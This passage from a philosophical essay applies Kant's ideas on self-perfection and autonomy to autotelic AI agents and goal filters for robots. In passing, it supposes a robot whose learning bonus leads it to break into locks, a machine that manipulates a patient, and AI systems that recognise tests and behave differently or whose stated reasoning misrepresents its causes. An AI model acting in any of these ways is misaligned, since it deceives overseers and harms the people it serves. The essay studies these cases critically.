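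Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, but it chose whichever came first on the list and rarely found the recipe. Its results improved when acrobatic moves replaced the potions, so the wording of the game explains part of its failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people and learned nearly all the recipes, though its runs varied less than people's did. Asking models to reason step by step, or to act like a student taking part in a study, did little to make their choices more like people's.

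All five models are now out of date, and the researchers acknowledge that newer ones may behave differently. They tried a later model, GPT-5.4, on the website people had used. It repeated its previous choice 84% of the time and got only 18% of the test recipes right.

These results don't refute OMNI, because choosing a potion for oneself is different from predicting what people would find interesting. A person with no wish to learn chess can still tell that it is more interesting than counting gravel. OMNI also gives little weight to anything the agent has already mastered, a safeguard the potion game lacked. Measuring learning progress corrects mistakes like GPT-5's habit of brewing the same potion, while a judgement of interest corrects mistakes like endlessly arranging cutlery. The experiment counts against dropping the progress measure and letting a language model choose the goals alone.

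### The physician and the poisoner

In the *Groundwork*, Kant notes that rules of skill specify how to achieve a purpose, regardless of "whether the purpose is rational and good". A physician's instructions for making a patient healthy and a poisoner's instructions for killing one are equally good as instructions if both work.

Kant then says that parents can't know what their children will want to do in later life, so they have them taught a great many things that might be useful. He thinks they are so anxious about this that they commonly fail to teach children to judge which purposes are worth having.

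Kant criticizes the parents for failing to teach their children to judge which ends are worth pursuing, not for teaching them broad skills. In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, he treats the same uncertainty about future ends as a reason for people to develop their powers. An engineer who trains an agent on thousands of goals to prepare it for any later task resembles these parents, though the engineer may have good reasons to leave the choice of task to people.

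Kant returned to the problem in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). In section 83, he describes skill as the most important condition for being able to pursue ends in general, but says it is not enough for choosing ends well. That also takes discipline, which frees the will from the tyranny of desires. A gifted accountant who gambles every night wouldn't be helped by another course in accounting, because his desire to gamble overrides his judgement. Discipline would remove that obstacle, but Kant regards it as purely negative, so the accountant would still have to decide what to do instead of gambling.

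In the *Lectures on Pedagogy*, which a former student published in 1803, Kant says that education should discipline children, make them skilful and teach them to get on in society, but also give them a disposition to choose only good ends. He describes good ends as those that everyone necessarily approves and that everyone could have at the same time. The poisoner's end fails this test because his victim can't share it. Kant also says that there is in a sense no limit to skill because there are so many possible ends, and this applies well to autotelic agents. Some skills, such as reading and writing, are good in every case, while others are good only for certain purposes.

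Kant's test for good ends is better at excluding ends than at ranking them. Everyone could approve equally of Ines becoming a doctor or a cellist, so the test rules out very little when she asks which skills are worth six hours a day.

### Sidgwick's objection

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) thought this was a general defect in Kant's idea of perfection. Kant presents a person's own perfection as an end in itself, but he explains it as the cultivation of one's powers, and of one's will, to meet the requirements of duty in general. Sidgwick concluded that the idea isn't determinate until someone states the other ends these powers should serve.

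Kant's answer to which abilities are worth having risks being circular. Suppose Marta asks which abilities she should develop and is told, "Those you need to do your duty." If she then asks what her duty is and is told, "To develop your abilities," she has learned nothing. Kant could hardly dismiss this objection, because he makes it himself against theories that base morality on perfection.

Kant can escape the circle because he also makes the happiness of others a duty, and what that duty requires depends on what particular people need and want. If Marta's mother-in-law is lonely and struggles with English, Marta has a reason to learn Portuguese rather than Latin. Moral perfection also gives some guidance, since a person who aims to fulfil all her duties must be able to notice when someone is in trouble, foresee the effects of her actions and keep her temper. These abilities matter in almost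 any life, whichever career Ines picks.

This reply answers the charge of circularity but leaves much undecided about which skills are worth having. Almost any skill could make somebody happy; even arranging cutlery in ninety ways might please wedding guests. A sailor alone on an island couldn't use the happiness of others to choose his skills. Kant would still say that he shouldn't let his mind decay, but it would be hard to say whether he should study the stars or carve wood.

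Sidgwick is therefore right that natural perfection doesn't determine which skills people should acquire. Someone who expects a moral theory to rank every option, as a utilitarian might, will find Kant's answer incomplete. But Kant deliberately leaves the choice to individuals, so for him it is enough that the other duties exclude some uses of a skill and give people reasons to favour certain others.

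### Interesting, good and one's own

Both OMNI and Kant's theory add a judgement about which goals are worth pursuing, because competence can't supply one. OMNI filters out trivial goals, whereas Kant is mainly worried about bad ones.

Kant's duty gives some protection against trivial skills. It tells people to become fit for whatever ends they may adopt, and learning a ninetieth way to lay a table would hardly make anyone fit for a new end. But this requirement doesn't exclude skill at poisoning. A course on undetectable poisons would be varied, difficult and full of new ideas, and the popularity of crime novels suggests that many people would find it fascinating. A model that accurately predicted human interest might rate it highly. The same model might give a low rating to changing an elderly patient's dressing for the two-hundredth time, although someone may have a duty to do it. Zhang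 and colleagues include "worthwhile" in their definition of interesting, but they mean worthwhile to learn. That depends on what a task adds to the agent's skills, not on how anyone will use them.

A better filter on skills wouldn't fully prevent misuse, because a physician and a poisoner need much of the same knowledge, such as how much of a drug is fatal. Even a pickpocket's nimble fingers have an honest use in a magic show. Kant wants people to develop their powers for the ends that reason sets. This restricts how they use their skills, but it probably makes very few skills not worth having. Kant's pupil learns to judge ends while learning chemistry, and a teacher can hope that this judgement will govern how the pupil uses the chemistry. If an AI agent has no such judgement, its designers have more reason to withhold some skills.

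The judgement in OMNI also doesn't belong to the learning agent. The language model's labels change how likely each task is to be practised, and the agent receives the next task. An engineer could count the language model as part of the agent, much as one can make Agent57 autotelic by redescribing it. The judgement would then belong to the agent, but the system would still have no way to assess whether what people find interesting is a good guide.

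Marta got her standards from other people too, but Kant expects a pupil eventually to judge ends by a principle he can apply on his own, including to what his teachers taught him. Zhang and colleagues would instead have people correct OMNI's model of interestingness when it goes wrong.

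## Does autonomy limit which ends may be chosen?

A pupil who judges ends by his own principle must also apply it to himself. How much choice this leaves him depends on which of four claims about autonomy is true. The claims are easy to confuse, and Kant holds only some of them.

1. The exclusion claim: an autonomous person must not adopt an end if her maxim for pursuing it could not be a universal law.
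2. The requirement claim: there are some ends that she has to adopt.
3. The priority claim: when her discretionary ends conflict with her obligatory ones, the discretionary ends must give way.
4. The completeness claim: her autonomy settles all her ends, so nothing is left to preference.

A person can accept one of these without the others. For example, a swimming club can forbid diving at the shallow end without making anyone swim lengths, and it can require ten lengths a week without deciding how members spend the rest of the hour.

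### Burglary, chess, idleness and an implant

Suppose Marta is thinking of learning chess, and her cousin Rui is learning to burgle houses. Bob, after years of drifting, has adopted a policy of never learning anything again. He has also read about an implant that would keep him content for life but leave him unable to form a plan.

| Project | Exclusion | Requirement | Priority | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
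| Learning to burgle | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Adds nothing | Forbidden |
| Learning chess | Allowed | Optional | Must not crowd out obligatory ends for good | Either compulsory or forbidden |
| Learning nothing | Disputed | Forbidden | Comfort must not replace self-development | Forbidden |
| Having the implant | Forbidden, on the humanity formula | Forbidden | Contentment must not replace self-development | Forbidden |

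Rui's maxim is roughly "When I am short of money I will take other people's things, in order to own more." If everyone did this, nobody could count on keeping anything, including what Rui stole. This is a contradiction only because he wants to keep the goods. If he burgled only for the thrill, Kant would have a better argument in the humanity formula, since Rui would be using the householders merely as a means to his excitement. On either argument the fault lies in the maxim rather than the skills, because a locksmith learns the same skills and does nothing wrong.

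More surprisingly, Kant's two obligatory ends don't rule out burglary by themselves. Burglary trains Rui's hands, his patience and his memory for floor plans. If he gives everything he steals to a hostel for homeless people, he also promotes the happiness of others. Moral perfection, the aim of fulfilling all one's duties, adds no prohibitions of its own, so it counts against him only because burglary is already wrong for another reason.

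Learning chess passes the universal-law test, but Marta has no duty to do it. If the completeness claim were true, she would be obliged either to learn chess or not to learn it. Ameriks (2022), reviewing Barbara Herman's book *The Moral Habitat*, attributes a view like this to Kant's younger contemporary J. G. Fichte, in whose system everything permitted is also required. Kant's remark about fish and meat shows that he rejects this view.

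The exclusion claim helps least with Bob's policy of learning nothing. Kant's argument about a world of idlers was meant to exclude such a policy, but Johnson's objection to that argument is hard to answer. The requirement claim rules out Bob's policy directly, because if he must have his own development as an end, he can't also resolve never to develop.

The implant is worse than idleness. Kant condemns drunkenness and gluttony in the *Doctrine of Virtue* because they leave a person temporarily unable to use his powers properly, and if one evening's stupor is wrong, a permanent one presumably is too. He places this prohibition among the strict duties to oneself, separate from the wide duty to develop one's talents. So Bob may decide how much to learn, but he may not destroy his ability to learn. The universal-law test is of little use here, since it's not obvious what would be contradictory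 about everyone having an implant. The stronger reason is that people must not act against humanity, the power to set ends.

On this view, people can give up or risk the use of their powers without doing wrong. A patient accepts a general anaesthetic to get better, and a firefighter risks a brain injury to get someone out of a building. Neither makes the loss of her powers her end or gives them up merely for comfort.

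### What the duty of self-perfection adds

An obligatory end excludes another end only if a person could not have both. Very few ends are incompatible with developing one's own powers. Chess, the cello, burglary and forgery are all compatible with it. The exceptions include a policy of learning nothing and the implant, though the implant was already wrong as an act against humanity. The distinctive contribution of the duty of natural perfection is therefore its argument against neglecting one's powers. Nearly all the other prohibitions, such as those on theft, lying promises and poisoning, come from the exclusion claim.

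Self-perfection also partly supports the priority claim. On the lenient reading of the duty's latitude, Marta can miss a class for a football match, but she can't give up every kind of learning for football. So her obligatory ends come before her discretionary ones as lasting commitments, but not on every occasion. The duty also doesn't rank the two obligatory ends, so it doesn't determine whether Marta should go to class or visit her sick neighbour.

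If Kant's contested argument that reason prescribes ends fails, the exclusion claim could still stand, since it needs only some categorical imperative. Rui would still be wrong to burgle, but Bob's policy might be permissible. Herman's argument from human fallibility, taken alone, would rule out the implant and a policy of learning nothing, but not neglecting a particular talent.

Kant's view therefore implies that an autonomous person isn't free to choose whatever ends she likes. But the duty of self-perfection is a poor argument for this, because it rules out so few ends. The better argument is that a law valid for every rational will can't permit every maxim.

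### Ends as a system and ends as choices

According to Ameriks, Herman describes duties as points on a map that leads to "a coordinated system of ends". They help people arrange their projects so that free and equal persons can live together. This differs from what the word "priority" suggests, which is that Marta wants two things and duty determines which she should pursue.

Martin (2007), reviewing Herman's earlier book *Moral Literacy*, explains how this might work. Before a person chooses between her desires, her commitments have already excluded some and altered others. Martin is a vegetarian who sometimes craves a chicken tamale. When she decides what to cook, the craving counts only as a wish for vegetarian Mexican food with a similar texture. In the same way, Ines's other commitments might shape her discretionary end of winning an audition, so that she considers only winning it by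 playing well and never thinks of bribing a judge.

Obligatory ends can also affect how someone pursues an end without forbidding the end itself. Herman's example, as Ameriks reports it, is an extravagant gift. If Marta gave a struggling friend a car, she would violate no right and break no fixed rule, but the friend might feel unable to disagree with her afterwards. Herman calls such acts "not impermissible" but "wrong nonetheless", a possibility that a list of forbidden ends would leave out.

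Martin doubts that people's minds are as orderly as Herman's theory requires. She takes the theory to say that people represent any consideration they admit to their thinking as enough to justify acting. But people often act on reasons they consider poor. Marta might play online chess until two in the morning while thinking that she should be asleep. Martin adds that the theory makes self-improvement rather odd, since Marta would be trying to get rid of her bad reasons while tacitly regarding them all as good. This is a serious objection to Herman's account of choice, but it weakens the priority claim less, because that claim is about how Marta ought to organise her ends and doesn't assume that she has already done so.

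The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that people confer value on their ends by choosing them, as Erkan (2025) explains in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*. Marta's resolution to win at chess gives her a reason to study openings only if she treats that resolution as having authority. She must therefore value her capacity to choose. Since other people have the same capacity, she must accept that their choices confer value too.

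This sounds permissive, but it explains well what is wrong with burglary. Rui relies on the authority of his own choices while ignoring that of the householders. It is less clear what Korsgaard could say to Bob. If choosing an end makes it valuable, then perhaps choosing the hammock makes lying in it valuable, and Bob can respect his capacity to choose without training it. Even her case against the implant is open to question. Bob would destroy what gives his contentment its value, but a choice can keep its authority after the chooser is gone, as a last will and testament does.

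Other philosophers object to the starting point. Paul Guyer argues that nobody can derive an objective value from a commitment. If Marta must value her choices because she couldn't otherwise be an agent, she can still ask why she should care about being one. Guyer thinks Kant treats freedom as having basic value. Andrea Sangiovanni similarly objects that Korsgaard assumes the value of rationality without explaining it. Erkan thinks an amended version of Korsgaard's theory can avoid these criticisms. If Guyer is right, the limit on Rui's ends comes from the value of everyone's freedom, not from anything Rui commits himself to by choosing. He still must not burgle, but an inconsistency in his thinking would no longer be enough to show why.

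### Autonomy with and without a guarantee

*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* takes the exclusion claim further than Kant does. John Hooker argues that behaviour is an action only if it can be explained both by its physical causes and by the agent's reasons. A mosquito's bite can be explained only by its causes, but when a household robot leaves the dishes because its mechanic warned it about rust, its behaviour can also be explained by its reasons, even if its owner could have predicted it from the robot's code.

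Hooker then argues that the reasons must be coherent, and that whatever justifies an action for one agent justifies it for everyone with the same reasons. Rui's reasons for burgling fail this test because they would no longer support burglary if everyone acted on them. They therefore can't explain his burglary, so it isn't an action. It follows that an autonomous machine always acts ethically. As Hooker and Tae Wan Kim put it in the published version of *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, ethics is an internal rather than external constraint on autonomy.

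This is hard to believe about Rui, who watched the house for six weeks, bought gloves and waited for the owners to go on holiday. His reasons may be bad, but a detective would use them to explain his conduct, probably correctly. Hooker accepts some unusual consequences of his view. He proposes to drop the idea of responsibility and ask instead which incentives would make people behave better.

Rui has autonomy in Kant's sense when he climbs through the window, but not in Hooker's. Dieter Schönecker explains in his chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (Kim and Schönecker, 2022) that, for Kant, even a scoundrel has an autonomous will, because to some extent he too wants to be good. The moral law is the law of Rui's own reason, so it binds him even while he breaks it.

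Hooker's conclusion follows from his definition of autonomy, so it gives no assurance about a robot that merely selects its own goals. An engineer would have to establish that the robot's reasons were coherent before calling it autonomous. Hooker also says that ethics places only "fairly modest constraints" on behaviour and that designers may implant any ethical goals they like. He therefore rejects the completeness claim. He does argue for a duty to promote other people's welfare, but none of his principles obviously requires Bob to get out of the hammock.

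In *Fully autonomous AI*, Totschnig defines full autonomy as deciding one's own goal or principle of action, so an agent with an unchangeable goal can't have it. Many writers on AI risk think a rational machine would never change its final goal, because doing so would make the original goal less likely to be achieved. Totschnig believes this argument rests on questionable assumptions about goals, and that a machine that developed a general understanding of the world and itself might well change its final goal.

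None of the four claims follows from this definition. A robot that stopped tidying its owner's kitchen to steal everything in the neighbour's would have exercised full autonomy. Totschnig recognises the problem and asks how confident people could be that the law such a machine chose would include respect for human beings.

Kant's obligatory ends are compatible with this sort of autonomy, because people are able to give them up even though they may not. Bob, for example, has given up his own development. Kant thinks Bob has a duty to keep it as an end because he could abandon it. A goal that an engineer had made impossible to abandon would not be obligatory in this sense.

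*Artificial Persons* argues that personhood requires more than the ability to revise one's ends. Ned Howells-Whitaker and Seth Lazar use John Rawls's account of a person as someone with two moral powers: the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, and a sense of justice, which involves acting from fair principles even when they are inconvenient. A person's conception of the good must also be reasonable. A machine that could rethink all its goals but cared nothing for fair terms with others would not qualify as a person.

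Rawls's conditions limit ends, but they don't require self-development. Rawls wanted an account of citizenship that people with very different philosophies could share, so he could hardly include a duty to oneself that most of them reject. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that an artificial person could aim to improve its abilities, help the needy or just follow its own peculiar interests. They don't think current AI systems have either of Rawls's two moral powers, and they expect a system to acquire these powers only if its designers set out to provide them.

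### A bonus, a filter and a principle

Designers can already restrict a machine's goals in several ways. Suppose an engineer builds a lock-repairing robot that chooses what to practice. She wants it to keep improving without breaking into houses.

She could start by giving the robot a self-improvement bonus equal to ten times its learning progress. On its owner's familiar locks it makes progress of 0.05 and earns 0.5. On the neighbour's unfamiliar locks it makes progress of 0.20 and earns 2.0. If she subtracts a penalty of 1 for touching the neighbour's locks, the robot still earns 1.0 from them, so it goes on breaking in. A penalty above 1.5 would stop it, but if the neighbour then bought a lock that offered progress of 0.40, the penalty would have to exceed 3.5.

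If a robot receives a bonus for improving its skills and a penalty for burglary, a large enough bonus can outweigh the penalty, whereas Kant prohibits burglary whatever the gain. The bonus does discourage the robot from neglecting its skills, but only while it can still improve them. Kant would call this arrangement heteronomous because it makes competence the basis of the robot's motivation.

The engineer could instead remove the neighbour's locks from the robot's goal space. This hard filter is much closer to the exclusion claim, because no amount of progress can return them to the goal space. But Kant's test applies to maxims, which include the agent's purpose and circumstances, while a goal such as "open lock 14" is the same for a burglar and for a locksmith the owner has called.

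A program might be able to take such limits into account. *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) suggests that a machine could test a maxim for consistency and, with some additional rules, classify the proposed action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Schönecker, who denies that machines can have practical reason, agrees that a program could probably run such a test.

Another limitation of a filter on goals is that it can only remove them. A robot that never selected any goal would always pass. A filter would also have missed Bob's fault in his twenties, which was failing to adopt an end he ought to have had rather than adopting a bad one. So even a perfect filter would satisfy the exclusion claim but not the requirement claim.

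The engineer also has to decide whose rules to use. In her chapter of Kim and Schönecker's collection, Ava Thomas Wright discusses an online experiment in which millions of people judged what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Most thought it should spare more people rather than fewer, but they also tended to favour high-status people over low-status people, and fit people over overweight people. Wright argues that a car programmed with these preferences would be an immoral machine, because it wouldn't respect people as equals.

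Wright recommends that designers begin with what Kant calls duties of right, which other people may enforce, and leave duties of virtue until later. Public law can define duties of right quite precisely, and a machine can comply with them whatever its motive. They also take precedence over anyone's private view of what would do the most good. For Wright, this is why nobody may push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, even to save five people. By the same reasoning, a robot may not burgle houses to benefit a hostel. But self-perfection is a duty of virtue, so a machine that fully met Wright's standard might never improve itself.

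Even rules from public law can conflict. Wright describes a town that requires drivers to stop at stop signs and forbids them to stop in front of military bases. If an official puts up a stop sign in front of a base, a filter that blocked every violation would forbid a self-driving car both to stop and to drive on. Wright thinks that the machine's logic should be able to represent such a conflict, but that a legitimate public authority has to resolve it.

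A different kind of limit concerns how a machine understands the people it serves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines should pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain about what these are, so that they have a reason to ask. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, likes the proposal but objects to treating human objectives as preferences to satisfy. She imagines refusing a medical treatment out of fear although she knows she ought to have it. A machine that tried to satisfy her preferences might decide that she really wants the treatment and manipulate her into accepting it. Wright would prefer a machine that respected her refusal and helped her with the fear, in which case her own power to set ends would limit the machine's goals.

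The engineer could combine a bonus with a filter. Her robot might then practise diligently, leave the neighbour's locks alone and behave better than most people. Wright would still deny that it was autonomous in Kant's sense. She argues that designers can program a machine to do what is right, but can't program it to choose freely to do so because it is right.

The most ambitious design would give the robot a principle that it could justify and apply to new cases. If asked why it won't open lock 14, the robot might answer that the owner hasn't agreed. It would open the door if the owner then called to say she had locked herself out, but not if the engineer said that the lock would teach it more than any other in town. The robot should also be able to examine its own bonus for progress, conclude that the bonus isn't always a good reason to practise, and act on that conclusion, as Marta can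 with her curiosity.

The robot's explanation might be only a plausible story. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite research showing that a language model's written reasoning doesn't always cause its answer. They suggest looking for consistency across many situations, for example by checking whether a system respects a democratic decision equally whether it is in the majority or the minority. Researchers can also alter a model's internal representations to see which considerations affect its conclusions. Such tests aren't conclusive, because a system may recognise a test and behave differently. But nobody can run them on Rui or Marta, so people might eventually have better evidence about a robot's reasons than about each other's.

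### Whether the principle could be the machine's own

Schönecker would deny that even a robot that passed all these tests had practical reason. On his reading of Kant, people use reason to work out what the moral law requires, but they recognise that it binds them through a feeling of respect. A feeling has to feel like something to whoever has it. He illustrates this with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Schönecker thinks there is nothing it is like to be a computer. He concludes that a computer can act in accordance with duty but never from duty, because it can't feel respect and so can't understand the moral law as binding.

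Schönecker himself considers two difficulties. One is that Kant's holy being wills what is good without any sense of constraint, which suggests that a will could follow the moral law without the feeling that people need. He replies that a holy being at least has a will, while a computer has none, though he admits that it isn't easy to say how a holy will acts for the sake of the law.

The other difficulty is that computers might come to have feelings. If minds evolved from matter, he can't rule this out, but he considers it very unlikely because a computer is so primitive compared with a brain, or even with a single living cell. This is probably the weakest part of his case. Nobody knows what kind of complexity gives rise to feelings, so comparing how complex two things are doesn't settle much.

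Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a machine without feelings could still act from principles of justice. They read Rawls as requiring a commitment that holds up under pressure, and they think training might produce in a machine what moral feeling produces in people. They also point out that Kant thought people could never be certain of having acted from duty, so it would be unfair to demand proof from a machine. This is a good answer to someone who asks for evidence of the robot's motives, but it doesn't refute Schönecker, whose claim is about what acting from duty is. Rawls's standard may be enough for deciding whether the robot could be a fellow citizen, but Kant's standard, as Schönecker reads him, is higher.

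In *Autonomous Reboot*, White discusses a dilemma that the philosopher Ryan Tonkens posed in 2009 for anyone who wants to build a machine that is autonomous in Kant's sense. If engineers give the machine moral rules that it can't question, its conduct comes from what Tonkens calls an "unchallengeable inclination", and the machine is heteronomous. If the machine is autonomous, then in Tonkens's view its makers have wronged it by creating it merely as a means to their own purposes. They would also owe it rights and have to accept that it could sometimes choose to do wrong, whereas most engineers want a reliable machine without these complications.

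Hooker answers the worry that built-in rules undermine a machine's autonomy by noting that nature and society implant goals in people too. But people can question what their parents taught them, so the reply doesn't cover a machine that can't question its rules.

Whether engineers would be using an autonomous machine merely as a means seems to depend on how they treat it. A couple might have a child partly because they need help on the farm, but they would wrong the child only if they treated it as nothing but a farmhand. An engineer who planned to wipe the machine's memory the first time it refused a job could not claim to treat it as more than a tool. White goes much further, arguing that people are morally required to create fully autonomous machines and would owe human rights to machines of the right kind.

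Benossi and Bernecker are more cautious in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*. They deny that robots can meet Kant's standards for moral agency, and argue that it is permissible to prevent robots from becoming moral persons because the intention is consistent with respect for human life and its rational nature. If they are right, the engineer can stop at the filter without wronging anyone.

Tonkens's point about reliability is harder to answer. No single mechanism can both guarantee that the robot will refuse to open lock 14 and leave the robot autonomous in refusing. The engineer can guarantee the refusal by having the filter make it impossible for the robot to open the lock, but then the refusal is the engineer's achievement. That guarantee is lost if the refusal depends on the robot's own judgement.

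She could still use both a principle and a filter. Marta has no wish to steal, and living under laws against theft doesn't make her honesty any less her own. Wright thinks forcing a truly autonomous machine to act on ethical principles would violate its freedom, but making it comply with duties of right might not, since those duties don't require any particular motive. Hooker similarly holds that coercion doesn't compromise an agent's autonomy if it prevents only the unethical behaviour. His example is a robot that wrecks the living room between mopping the kitchen and cleaning the toilet. Its owner may install a fix that stops it whenever it starts wrecking the furniture, as long as it can carry on mopping.
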